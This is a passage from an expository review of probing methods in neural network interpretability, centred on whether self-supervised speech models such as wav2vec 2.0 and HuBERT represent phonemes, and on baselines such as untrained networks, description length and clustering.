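Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort behind a probe's accuracy as well as the accuracy itself. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, she would need only

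L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

bits, where yᵢ is the label of example i. A label that the probe predicts with 99% confidence costs about 0.01 bits, and one to which it gives a 1% chance costs about 6.6. But Bob does not have the probe, so Alice has to pay for that too.

Voita and Titov calculate the total number of bits in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, and precise weights take more bits than imprecise ones. In the online code, she never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, then she and the receiver train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the representations, the probe learns it early and the later blocks take few bits.

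Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%). This layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, which is enough for looking up a random tag but not for telling whether "light" is a noun or an adjective. Description length was shorter for real tags, as expected, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for random ones. One layer up, the figures were 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random ones. The variational method also removes neurons that the probe does not need. On ELMo's lowest layer, it left the probe's two hidden layers with 33 and 49 neurons for real tags, and 214 and 137 for random ones. Across ten probe designs tested on this layer, accuracy was higher for random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for real tags in all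 ten.

For phonemes, this is a better measure than accuracy because it penalises arbitrary groupings. A probe needs more information to learn an irregular set of 39 classes than a regular one. But the measure only compares labellings the researcher has thought of, and it can't distinguish between equally simple ones. In the voice onset time example, Alice can send all the labels by sending one threshold, which takes about 7 bits if she rounds it to the nearest millisecond. A threshold of 30 milliseconds takes the same number of bits as one of 50, and a division into three takes only about 7 more.

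### Information a task does not need

Even a simple pattern that a model learns in training may have no role in the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) constructed such a case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. From a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they extracted 69,652 in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense. A network trained on only these pairs can't use tense to reach its decision, because tense never varies. For comparison, they trained the same network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

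They then probed both networks for tense, with chance at 50%. In one design, the probe scored 82.93% on the network trained on mixed tenses and 82.79% on the network for which tense was useless. Results were similar when they probed for whether the subject or object was singular.

Much of this information came from the word vectors that Ravichander and colleagues gave the networks at the start. Those vectors had already been trained on other text and contain a good deal of grammar. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell sharply, to 63.75% with mixed tenses and 63.07% with past tense only. Both scores were still above chance and almost equal.

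They also built an artificial task in which the network had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks performed the main task equally well but retained less information about the "c", which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information the task does not require. A speech model with 768 numbers per frame may also have spare capacity.

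Phonemes could well help a model fill in hidden stretches of speech, so speech models may not keep phoneme information by accident. Ravichander and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately made tense useless. Their result shows that a model doesn't necessarily need information just because a probe can decode it, but it leaves open whether any particular model uses what a probe finds.

Ravichander and colleagues think that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarising a later review of probing, calls a negative result weak evidence of absence, since the property may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Both views can be right, because the failure of a good nonlinear probe is much stronger evidence of absence than the failure of a linear one.

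### Probes on untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it makes a useful baseline. Probes often do surprisingly well on one, and a little algebra explains why. Suppose a linear probe with weights w can classify the input x, and an untrained layer computes h = Ax, where A is a random square matrix. Such a matrix is almost certain to have an inverse, so

w·x = (wᵀA⁻¹)·h

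and a linear probe with weights wᵀA⁻¹ is exactly as accurate on h as the old one was on x. Real layers are not linear and lose some information, but often not much.

An untrained layer can improve a probe's accuracy by mixing in context. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy was 91.3% on the word vectors alone, 95.7% after the random layers and 97.8% in the first trained layer. More than half of the gain needed no training above the word vectors. Description length separated the trained and random layers more clearly, at 209 and 273 kilobits. But when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the description length measured with the variational code was slightly shorter for the random version of the second layer than for the trained one.

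*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turned the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The proposed test for probes compares the accuracy on a trained network with the accuracy on B randomised copies:

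p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. The paper applied this test to BERT, a 2018 language model, using probes that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, because much of that information is already in the word vectors and survives the random layers. Comparing probes only with random guessing would therefore credit the network with information that was already in its input.

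In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here training did make a difference. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing these vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically significant by the final layers.

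An untrained network seems to retain more information about a property when that property is more obvious in the input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) used linear regression to recover the positions of people and animals in pictures from DINOv3, an image model. With random weights, the representations explained 41% of the variation in people's positions but only 17% for animals, which were smaller. The trained model explained 88% over all positions. Phonemes also range from obvious to subtle. The hiss of an /s/ is obvious, while /d/ and /g/ differ mainly in brief glides between resonances, so a single average could hide large differences between phonemes. Speech researchers also use untrained models as baselines, alongside plain acoustic measurements.

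Methods that find features without preset labels have a related problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Another language model then describes what each feature responds to, and researchers score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to randomised versions of them. Descriptions for the trained and randomised models scored about equally well in many settings, especially for the larger models. Features from the randomised models mostly responded to a single word or word fragment, while those from the trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers, but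 the standard scores did not reflect this difference.

Researchers can randomize the autoencoder's dictionary instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real language models but fixed some of the autoencoders' weights at random values or kept them close to their starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the team used the features to edit the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Good scores for interpretability or editing therefore do not show that the dictionary contains the model's own units.

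Other methods do separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in three language models and their randomised versions. In two of the randomised models no feature reached the threshold, and in the third 11 did. An open-ended search of the three randomised models found only one candidate feature, and that feature made no sense. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how the features in a layer's output depend on the features in its input. Each output feature consistently depended on fewer input features in trained networks than in random ones. This method may be able to distinguish the two because it measures what the network computes rather than what information is present.

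### What a good probe result shows

Defenders of probing can accept all this and still argue that training has made a property easy to read out if a simple probe clearly does better on the trained model than on either an untrained copy or the raw input, and can't learn random labels.

Arithmetic supports part of this reply. At 16 bits each, the roughly 30,000 weights of a linear phoneme probe could hold about 480,000 bits. TIMIT's five hours contain about 900,000 frames, and memorising a random phoneme for each frame would take log₂ 39, or about 5.3 bits. The total is almost 4.8 million bits, about ten times what the probe can hold. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) derives a general bound of this kind. If the model holds no information about the labels, a limited probe's accuracy on its own training data approaches chance as the data grow. High accuracy therefore means that the information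 came from the representation. The representation could still have taken that information from the sound, so the untrained baseline is also needed.

A neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, just as a linear probe does for each class, so the next layer could read anything a linear probe can. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes this comparison, but also shows that the number of features that can be linearly readable grows exponentially with the number of neurons, while the next layer has only as many linear probes as it has neurons. Most readable features therefore can't have their own neuron to read them, and a speech model certainly could not have one for each of 275 billion phoneme groupings.

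Researchers disagree about how simple a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes one camp that wants minimal probes, so that results can be attributed to the representation rather than the probe, and another that wants the most powerful probe available, since a weak one underestimates the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. The two aims are compatible if researchers specify what they claim to measure. A linear probe measures what information is linearly readable, while a more powerful one comes closer to measuring all the information present.

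A probe can find a property in a model's representations without showing that the model uses it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, performed at its ceiling on every layer, but shifting the representation along an axis between vision and language had the largest effect at one early layer. In a second model, BAGEL, the information was concentrated in certain layers, but shifting a single dimension had no effect.

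A probe's weights also don't show whether the model uses the category the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features most closely aligned with it. Switching those features off rarely changed the language model's behaviour. Switching off features chosen partly by how active they were changed it in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often.

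*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, ranks such claims by strength. Weak decodability means a probe works on new examples similar to its training examples. Strong decodability means the probe still works, without retraining, after the experimenter changes the part of the input that the property depends on. Steerability means the model uses the signal when it makes decisions.

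The model in the voice onset time example passes the first two tests with any of the three labellings. If an experimenter edits a recording to lengthen its voice onset time from 20 to 40 milliseconds, the probe with the cut at 30 correctly changes its output from /b/ to /p/. The model can also appear to pass the third test, because changing v inside the network from 20 to 40 changes its prediction. But changing v from 40 to 60, which does not cross the boundary, changes the prediction by exactly the same amount, which shows that the boundary comes from the researcher and not the model. Removing or shifting phoneme information in a speech model can show that the information matters, but to show that the model treats it as phonemes, researchers need to compare changes that cross a phoneme boundary with equally large ones that do not.

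## Phoneme probes on speech models and their baselines

Linear probes classify phonemes far more accurately from trained speech models than from plain measurements of the sound. Ma and colleagues measured the difference in 2020 on six versions of TIMIT: the original, one recorded with a second microphone, and four sent over telephone lines or mobile networks. They scored the probes by F1. For /s/, for example, F1 combines the share of the probe's /s/ labels that are correct with the share of actual /s/ frames that it finds. They averaged the scores over phonemes so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

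| Input to the probe | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in 40 frequency bands | 38.3 | 46.1 |
| MFCCs | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Mockingjay | 40.6 | 47.5 |
| wav2vec | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| vq-wav2vec | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| DeCoAR | 67.1 | 67.2 |

The last four rows show early self-supervised models. Always guessing the most common label scores 1.1. Mockingjay, which was trained on about a third as much audio as the other three, scored barely higher than the acoustic measurements. Self-supervised training therefore doesn't guarantee that phonemes are easy to decode.

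The neural probe, which had two hidden layers, beat the linear one by about 8 points on the acoustic measurements but by less than 1 point on the three best models. Some of the phoneme information that the linear probe found in DeCoAR was therefore already in the sound, in a form that a linear probe can't extract. With the neural probe, DeCoAR's lead over the frequency bands shrank from 29 points to 21, and a more powerful probe might shrink it further.

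DeCoAR and vq-wav2vec were also less affected by a change in recording conditions. When Ma and colleagues trained a probe on one version of TIMIT and tested it on another, F1 fell by half for the acoustic measurements but by only 12–14% for these two models.

Later models score higher, though mostly not in their final layers. *Contrastive Siamese Network for Semi-supervised Speech Recognition* (2022) trained a network in the same way as wav2vec 2.0 and probed each layer with a small neural network. Accuracy rose from 65.9% at the first layer to 91.2% at the 17th, then fell to 70.2% in the last few layers. The drop is probably because wav2vec 2.0's training pushes the last layers to resemble the network's input. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, found a similar but milder pattern in a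 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, where F1 peaked at 0.83 in layer 8 and fell to 0.69 in the last layer.

The convolutional layers have a smaller advantage over plain acoustic features. *Evaluating the Representation of Vowels in Wav2Vec Feature Extractor* (2025) reports that they need extensive training to match MFCCs on vowels.

### Untrained networks

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, compared trained speech models with randomly initialised copies. None of the earlier phoneme-probing studies they reviewed had done this, including one that Alishahi and Chrupała had co-written. They used two models that transcribed speech, a transformer and a recurrent network, and a second recurrent network that matched spoken captions to pictures. A recurrent network processes the frames in order and carries information from each one to the next.

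On single frames, the probe did clearly better on the trained transformer than on its random copy. For the picture-matching network, it did almost as well on the random copy as on the trained one at every layer, and the results for the recurrent recogniser were similar. Chrupała and colleagues write that if they had used only this method, they would have concluded that training hardly affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

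They think the difference comes from how the two architectures mix frames. A random recurrent layer blends each frame with the one before, which gives a linear probe some useful local context. A random transformer layer blends each frame with the whole utterance, which makes information about any one moment harder to recover. An untrained transformer is therefore an easy baseline to beat. When Tanibata and colleagues probed wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT after only 100 training steps, F1 was about 0.18. Ma and colleagues' linear probes got 0.38 from plain acoustics. Although the data and probes differ, this suggests that phonemes are harder to read from an almost untrained transformer than from the acoustics. If a study compares a trained transformer only with an untrained one, some of the improvement may therefore come from recovering information that the untrained architecture had obscured.

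Chrupała and colleagues also averaged each network's activity over a whole utterance and trained a probe to predict which phonemes the utterance contained. This separated trained networks from random ones much more clearly than frame-level probes did, and they recommend using both. But they found that averaging brought the random recurrent networks' vectors close to zero, which left the probe little signal to use. The wider gap may therefore be due as much to a worse baseline as to better detection of learning.

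The same caution applies to language models that take in sound directly. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) probed Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that receives raw sound in 40-millisecond frames without first passing it through a separate speech network. With 57 of TIMIT's labels, F1 was 0.04 at the input, 0.646 at layer 11 and 0.08 at the last layer, 48. With shuffled labels, it was about 0.015.

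The rise to layer 11 looks dramatic partly because a linear probe could hardly have done well at the input. The same vowel produces different pressure values depending on where in the vibration a frame starts, so no fixed weighted sum of those values can identify it. An MFCC baseline would better show what Gemma added.

### The aspiration study

Martin and colleagues tested whether HuBERT represents phonemes in addition to pronunciation. They used recordings of one person reading 26,793 English words and 9,592 made-up words, each in isolation. They represented each sound by averaging HuBERT's frames over its duration.

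Martin and colleagues trained two linear probes on every layer, one with phonemic labels, which group the "p" in "speak" with the "p" in "peak", and one with phonetic labels, which group it with the "b" in "beak". They repeated this for the pairs /t/-/d/ and /k/-/g/ and averaged the results.

A probe could use a shortcut on the phonemic task by labeling a sound /p/ whenever it detected either a puff of air or a preceding [s]. To prevent this, Martin and colleagues added a third class of other sounds that come between an [s] and a vowel. Each probe had to distinguish all three classes, so a preceding [s] was no longer enough to identify a /p/.

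They compared the standard HuBERT with a copy trained on non-speech recordings, an untrained copy, and the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands. They scored each by the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of another, averaged over the pairs of classes. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Both probes' scores rose from near chance to high within the first several convolutional layers of all three networks, then dipped at the last convolutional layer. In the transformer layers, scores were close to perfect for both trained networks and much lower for the untrained one, though still above chance.

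The network trained on non-speech recordings also reached the ceiling, so these scores can't show that HuBERT learned the contrast from speech. Martin and colleagues therefore made the task harder by keeping only the directions in which each network's representations vary most. They chose the number of directions so that two other probes could distinguish consonants from vowels and stressed vowels from unstressed ones, while two more would fail to classify the sound four places earlier or later as a consonant or a vowel. This left 16 directions for the speech-trained and untrained networks and 8 for the non-speech one.

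With fewer directions, the speech-trained network did best. In its late convolutional and early transformer layers, the phonemic probe did better than the phonetic one, but the phonetic probe gradually caught up in later layers. The speech-trained network's lead over the untrained network is good evidence that training matters, but its lead over the non-speech network is weaker evidence because that network had half as many directions.

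Martin and colleagues attribute HuBERT's success to its architecture and its training on speech. Passing sound through many random filters is enough to make broad distinctions, such as consonant against vowel, readable. The frequency bands showed the opposite pattern, preserving the fine differences between stops but doing poorly on the broad distinctions. Only training on speech gave a network that did well on both with little noise.

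The untrained and non-speech networks also did better on the phonemic task than on the phonetic one, which is evidence against a phonemic interpretation. An untrained network can't have learned English phonemes, so something in the recordings must have made the phonemic grouping easier. Martin and colleagues suggest that this speaker may have pronounced the stops of "speak" and "beak" differently, in which case the phonetic probe had to group two unlike sounds together. They conclude that confounds probably remain.

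The third class doesn't fully block the shortcut either. Suppose a representation contains three numbers, each 0 or 1: a for aspiration, s for a preceding [s], and c for any kind of "p" or "b".

| Sound | a | s | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in "peak" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stop in "speak" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop in "beak" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third class | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe can score the three classes as follows and pick the highest:

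/p/: a + s
/b/: ½
third class: 2s − 2c

For "speak", the scores are 1, ½ and 0, so the probe outputs /p/. It also classifies the other three rows correctly. None of the three numbers represents /p/, and the probe groups "peak" with "speak" only because its training labels do. HuBERT could easily contain these numbers, since its frames carry information about neighbouring sounds. A probe could therefore score perfectly on the phonemic task even if the network represents only pronunciation and context.

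Later work kept the non-speech comparison but mostly used different measures. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) used both untrained and non-speech networks in a listening experiment, and a 2026 study used a non-speech network to follow models through training.

### When phonemes become readable during training

de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, trained two wav2vec 2.0 and four HuBERT models on 831 hours of Dutch. Two of the HuBERT models predicted MFCC clusters. The other two predicted clusters of the first pair's sixth-layer representations, as the standard HuBERT does. The team analysed every 1,000th training step up to step 100,000 and compared the results with a wav2vec 2.0 trained on 900 hours of non-speech sound.

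Instead of a probe's accuracy, they measured how well the representations cluster by label. They took 50 examples of each of 37 Dutch phones from one audiobook reader, and averaged the frames of each example. For every example they calculated

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from examples with the same label and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 when the labels have nothing to do with the distances.

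In the wav2vec 2.0 model whose training they describe in detail, the match with plain acoustics rose sharply over the first 10,000 steps and then levelled off. Around step 10,000, the phone score and most of the other linguistic scores overtook those of the non-speech model. The two grammar scores did so at about 25,000 and 50,000 steps. Most scores stopped improving before step 100,000 and changed very little from there to step 200,000.

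de Heer Kloots and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the checkpoints to transcribe Dutch. On one set of audiobooks, models from step 1,000 still got more than half of the words wrong, no better overall than models from step 100. By step 10,000 the error rate was 25–33%, and by step 100,000 it was 8–11%. The representations thus became more useful over the same period in which phones became more distinct, although this doesn't show that one caused the other.

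De Heer Kloots and colleagues' silhouette scores can be high even if the original representations don't form clusters. Before measuring distances, they used the labels to find the 36 directions that best separated the phones, and discarded the rest. In the toy model where a large number varies with voice and context and a small one distinguishes /d/ from /g/, this step would keep the small number and discard the large one. The silhouette score would be almost perfect, even though the model's own distances barely reflect the difference between the two phones. Because it uses the labels this way, the measure is closer to a probe than an ordinary silhouette score is. The team did score examples that it had not used to choose the directions, and it treated the non-speech model in the same way, so the advantage it found for speech training still holds.

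Tanibata and colleagues followed English models for longer, using TIMIT labels and a probe with one hidden layer. F1 for HuBERT rose from 0.18 at step 100 to 0.48 at step 5,000 and 0.76 at step 650,000. About half of the gain came by step 5,000, a stage at which the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 had not yet overtaken its non-speech counterpart. They had no non-speech model, so their results don't show how much of the early rise required speech.

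Finding phone boundaries needed much less training. Boundary F1, with a one-frame tolerance, was already 0.65–0.68 at step 100 and ended at 0.76–0.79. An almost untrained network can detect that the sound has changed, so finding boundaries is poor evidence that a model divides speech into phonemes.

The layer where phonemes are easiest to read depends on what the model has to predict. HuBERT's second round starts again from random weights, with the same training objective but new cluster labels. After 250,000 steps, phonemes were easiest to read at layer 5 in the first round and at layer 9 in the second. Huo and Dunbar had already concluded in 2025 that the new labels, rather than the objective, explain why HuBERT differs from wav2vec 2.0. Those labels were made from representations in which phonemes are already fairly easy to read, so the second model's categories partly come from the first.

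### How labels hide variation

TIMIT's usual 39 classes differ slightly from the phonemes of English. They come from a scheme that Kai-Fu Lee and Hsiao-Wuen Hon published in 1989 for testing speech recognisers. The scheme merges the middle consonant of "measure" with the "sh" of "ship", although that difference distinguishes "confusion" from "Confucian". It also keeps a separate class for the flap, the quick tap that many Americans use for both the "t" of "writer" and the "d" of "rider". If a probe labels a flap as /t/ or /d/, as a phonemic analysis would, that counts as an error.

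Merging the labels also hides differences within each class. Ma and colleagues trained their probes on all 61 labels and merged the answers afterwards, so the "measure" and "ship" consonants could occupy separate regions of a model's representations and still count as one correctly identified class.

Studies of the same recordings can even differ on when a [p] begins. When a speaker says [p], the lips close for a moment before they release the air, and TIMIT labels this closure separately. Lee and Hon's scheme counts the closure as silence, and Tanibata and colleagues exclude silence. *[b] = [d]* (2026) joins the closure to the release. It also leaves out diphthongs, vowels that change quality partway through.

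Frames that straddle a boundary between phones cause a similar problem. Gemma's frames last 40 milliseconds, and in nearly a third of those containing speech, no single phone filled as much as 80% of the frame. Rahul and colleagues labelled each of these mixed frames with whichever phone filled most of it. Removing them hardly changed the peak F1, which was 0.646 without them and 0.649 with them. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show mixed frames are as easy to classify as clean ones, because clean frames dominate both scores.

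Averaging removes movement within a sound. Suppose a representation changes steadily during a sound, so that at time t, running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, it is

h(t) = p + (1 − t)·u + t·v

where p belongs to the sound itself, u to the preceding neighbour and v to the following one. The average over the whole sound is

p + ½(u + v)

The average doesn't show the direction of change. If one of the model's numbers rises from 1 to 3 during one /d/ and falls from 3 to 1 during another, the average is 2 for both. Neighbouring sounds still affect the average, though, so /d/ before /i/ and /d/ before /u/ have different averages.

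Researchers can use the central frame instead, and Choi and colleagues found that their results on phonological features did not depend on averaging. In the formula, setting t to ½ gives the same vector as the average. Agreement between the two methods eases concerns about noise, but neither captures how the representation changes during the sound.

Martin et al. and de Heer Kloots et al. each tested a single voice. This keeps differences between speakers from being mistaken for differences between phonemes, but neither study tested whether its phoneme categories hold across voices.

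In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech recognisers trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another keep traces of the first. The switch was meant to imitate children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language. For their phoneme probe, they merged allophones across English, French and German into 51 shared phonemes and gave each frame the label that filled most of it.

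Shared labels make the languages easy to compare, but they discard differences between them. French speakers usually pronounce /p/ without the puff of air that German speakers give it at the start of a word. If both pronunciations share a label, telling them apart does not improve the probe's score, even though an early language might leave just this kind of trace.

Plantinga and colleagues also excluded 5 of their 93 models because the probe labelled fewer than half of the frames correctly at the middle layer. They suspected that these models could not distinguish one or more common phonemes. Excluding them may be reasonable in a study of forgotten languages, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of whether recognisers learn phonemes, because it removes possible evidence that they don't.

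The researchers call layers 5–8 "phonemic" because the probe did best there, and layers 1–4 "pre-phonemic". Their clearest result doesn't depend on either term. A recogniser trained on German and then French relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than one trained only on French needed to learn it. The advantage was smallest when the researchers swapped the first four layers between the two recognisers. Those layers evidently retain something useful from German, but whether it is "pre-phonemic" depends on what a probe with 51 merged labels can detect.

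### Phonemes or a map of sounds

Phoneme probes do much better on trained models than on plain acoustic features, and they eventually do better on speech-trained models than on models trained on other sounds. These baselines rule out the explanation that probes only recover what was in the sound or what any large network would provide. Probes also work on speakers they were not trained on.

Tanibata and colleagues provide perhaps the best evidence of abstraction. In layers 5–8 of HuBERT, average F1 for phonemes rose from 0.65 at the end of the first training round to 0.74 at the end of the second, while the share of variation in speaker pitch that a probe could explain fell from 0.85 to 0.78. English phonemes don't depend on pitch, so a model that was forming phoneme categories should show this pattern.

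But these results would fit a model without any categories equally well. Feldman and colleagues propose that infants first learn the distances between sounds and only later divide them into categories. A model that had learned such distances would give little weight to pitch and more to the resonances that distinguish vowels, and a probe could then draw accurate boundaries through its continuous map of sounds. Ma and colleagues' probes mostly confused similar sounds, such as /s/ with /z/, but these errors would be expected with either a continuous map or neighbouring categories.

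A small change to the aspiration study would better test whether the model itself groups the stop in "speak" with /p/. Martin and colleagues trained their phonemic probe on labelled examples of that stop, so the probe learned its category from the labels. They could instead train a probe only on words like "peak" and "beak", then test it on "speak". If the probe classified the stop as /b/, the representation would be following the pronunciation. If it classified the stop as /p/ for many speakers, and a probe on plain acoustics did not, the grouping would have come from the model.

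## Sound units found without phoneme labels

Researchers can keep their own categories out of the first step by having an algorithm group sounds without phoneme labels and comparing the groups with phonemes only afterwards. The groups are mostly finer than phonemes, and how well they seem to match phonemes depends on the measure.

### Learning [ɹ] and [l] without learning consonants

At 6–8 months, American and Japanese babies are about equally good at telling [ɹ] from [l], as in "rock" and "lock". By 10–12 months, the American babies are better. In *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021) reproduced this difference with an algorithm that learned only units smaller than a consonant. The usual explanation, that the American babies have learned the consonants of English, may therefore be unnecessary.

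They trained it on recordings of adults speaking either English or Japanese, without transcripts or any marks showing where sounds begin and end. For each language, they trained one model on about 19.5 hours of news read aloud by 96 speakers and another on about 9 hours of spontaneous speech from 20 speakers. Every 10 milliseconds, they described the sound in a 25-millisecond window with 39 numbers, namely 13 MFCCs and their first and second rates of change.

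The algorithm was a Gaussian mixture model, which treats these points as coming from many overlapping bell-shaped clouds. It estimates the position, shape and number of the clouds from the data. For a new frame x, the trained model gives the probability that each cloud k produced it:

p(k | x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

where πₖ is the weight of the cloud, μₖ its centre, Cₖ its shape and spread, and N the bell curve these define.

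Schatz and colleagues then measured ABX error on the probabilities. The models trained on English were much better at distinguishing [ɹ] from [l] than those trained on Japanese. The gap appeared with one hour of training speech and widened with more. The Japanese models showed no comparable deficit for [w] and [j], as in "wet" and "yet". For 81.7% of 1,295 pairs of English or Japanese sounds, training on the matching language gave the lower error.

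However, the clouds were not consonants and vowels. There were 10 to 20 times as many clouds as phonemes in the language, and each cloud stayed the most probable one for only about 23 milliseconds, a quarter of the average phoneme length of 92 milliseconds in the read recordings.

For a third test, Schatz and colleagues took ten recordings of the same word and noted the most probable cloud at the midpoint of the word's middle sound. The model used about two different clouds when one person had said the word all ten times, and about three when the recordings came from ten speakers. These counts are low estimates, because the team allowed for misalignment by accepting any cloud that was most probable at some point within 46 milliseconds on either side, if that reduced the total. A recogniser trained with phoneme labels reliably put one speaker's ten recordings in a single category, so poor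 recordings can't explain the result.

The simulation shows that Feldman and colleagues' idea, that babies learn to distinguish sounds before they have categories, could work on real speech. It mainly concerns one pair of sounds and, as Schatz and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show that babies learn this way. The algorithm treats each frame as independent, so nothing in it favours phoneme-length units. A different algorithm might find longer units, but preliminary tests suggested that forcing this one to use fewer clouds would not be enough.

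A probe could learn which clouds belong to which phoneme, so one could still argue that phonemes are implicit in the clouds. Schatz and colleagues answer that this would support a claim about babies only if the baby's mind had a plausible way to read out the categories and there were evidence that it does so.

### Clustering HuBERT's representations

The Gaussian mixture received only short snatches of sound. HuBERT's representations also carry information from the rest of the utterance, so clusters of them could be closer to phonemes. Researchers usually find these clusters with k-means. They choose the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm starts with K provisional centres. It assigns every frame to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its frames, and repeats these two steps until the assignments settle. Each round reduces the total

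Σₜ ‖hₜ − μ_c(t)‖²

where hₜ is the representation of frame t and μ_c(t) is the centre of its cluster. The cluster's number then serves as the frame's discrete unit.

K-means returns K clusters whether or not the data contain any. The model in the earlier example stores voice onset time as a number spread evenly from 0 to 100 milliseconds, with no boundaries between categories. K-means would still divide that range at 50 with K = 2, and at 25, 50 and 75 with K = 4.

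*Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech* (Wells, Tang and Richmond, 2022) compared HuBERT's units with different classes of English sounds and concluded that the units correspond to events smaller than a phone. HuBERT tends to represent the closure and the release of a stop such as [p] with different units, so a single consonant becomes a sequence of units. The units still follow real phonetic events, much as TIMIT's separate closure labels do.

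Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, studied the codebook that wav2vec 2.0 uses for its training targets. It has two parts with 320 entries each. For every phone in TIMIT, they counted how often each of the 640 entries occurred, and measured the spread as entropy:

H = −Σᵤ p(u) log₂ p(u)

where p(u) is the share of entry u. Entropy is 0 if a phone always gets the same entry and about 9.3 bits if it gets all 640 equally often. The average was 3.97 bits, which is the same as an even spread over about 16 entries. For XLSR, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, it was 3.52 bits.

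No phone had an entropy of 0, which Abdullah and colleagues take as confirmation that units and phones do not correspond one to one. The lack of zeros alone is weak evidence, because wav2vec 2.0 picks an entry from each of the two parts of its codebook for every frame. If the counts include both entries, even a phone that was always assigned the same two would have an entropy of 1 bit, though the averages are well above 1 bit.

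Vowels were more spread out than consonants (4.28 bits against 3.78), and /v/ more than /f/ (4.40 against 3.41). Abdullah and colleagues did not control for speakers or neighbouring sounds, so they can't say how much of the spread each one causes. They also found that similar phones use similar entries, with /k/, /b/, /d/ and /p/ closest to /g/. More surprisingly, /h/ grouped with the stops, perhaps because the puff of air in [pʰ], [tʰ] and [kʰ] is a noise much like [h]. English phonology treats that puff as part of /p/, /t/ or /k/, so here the entries seem to reflect the sound rather than the phoneme. This may be because they encode the output of the convolutional layers, which covers only 25 milliseconds.

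### How to measure a match

Nguyen, Sagot and Dupoux (2022) reported a close match in *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?*. They clustered representations from CPC, an earlier self-supervised model that learns by predicting upcoming frames, and calculated how often each cluster's frames belonged to each phoneme. With 20 clusters the match was limited, but with 50 they saw "a clear correspondence", except for a few sounds such as "ch" and "oy". With 500, most of these exceptions had their own clusters, and many phonemes had several.

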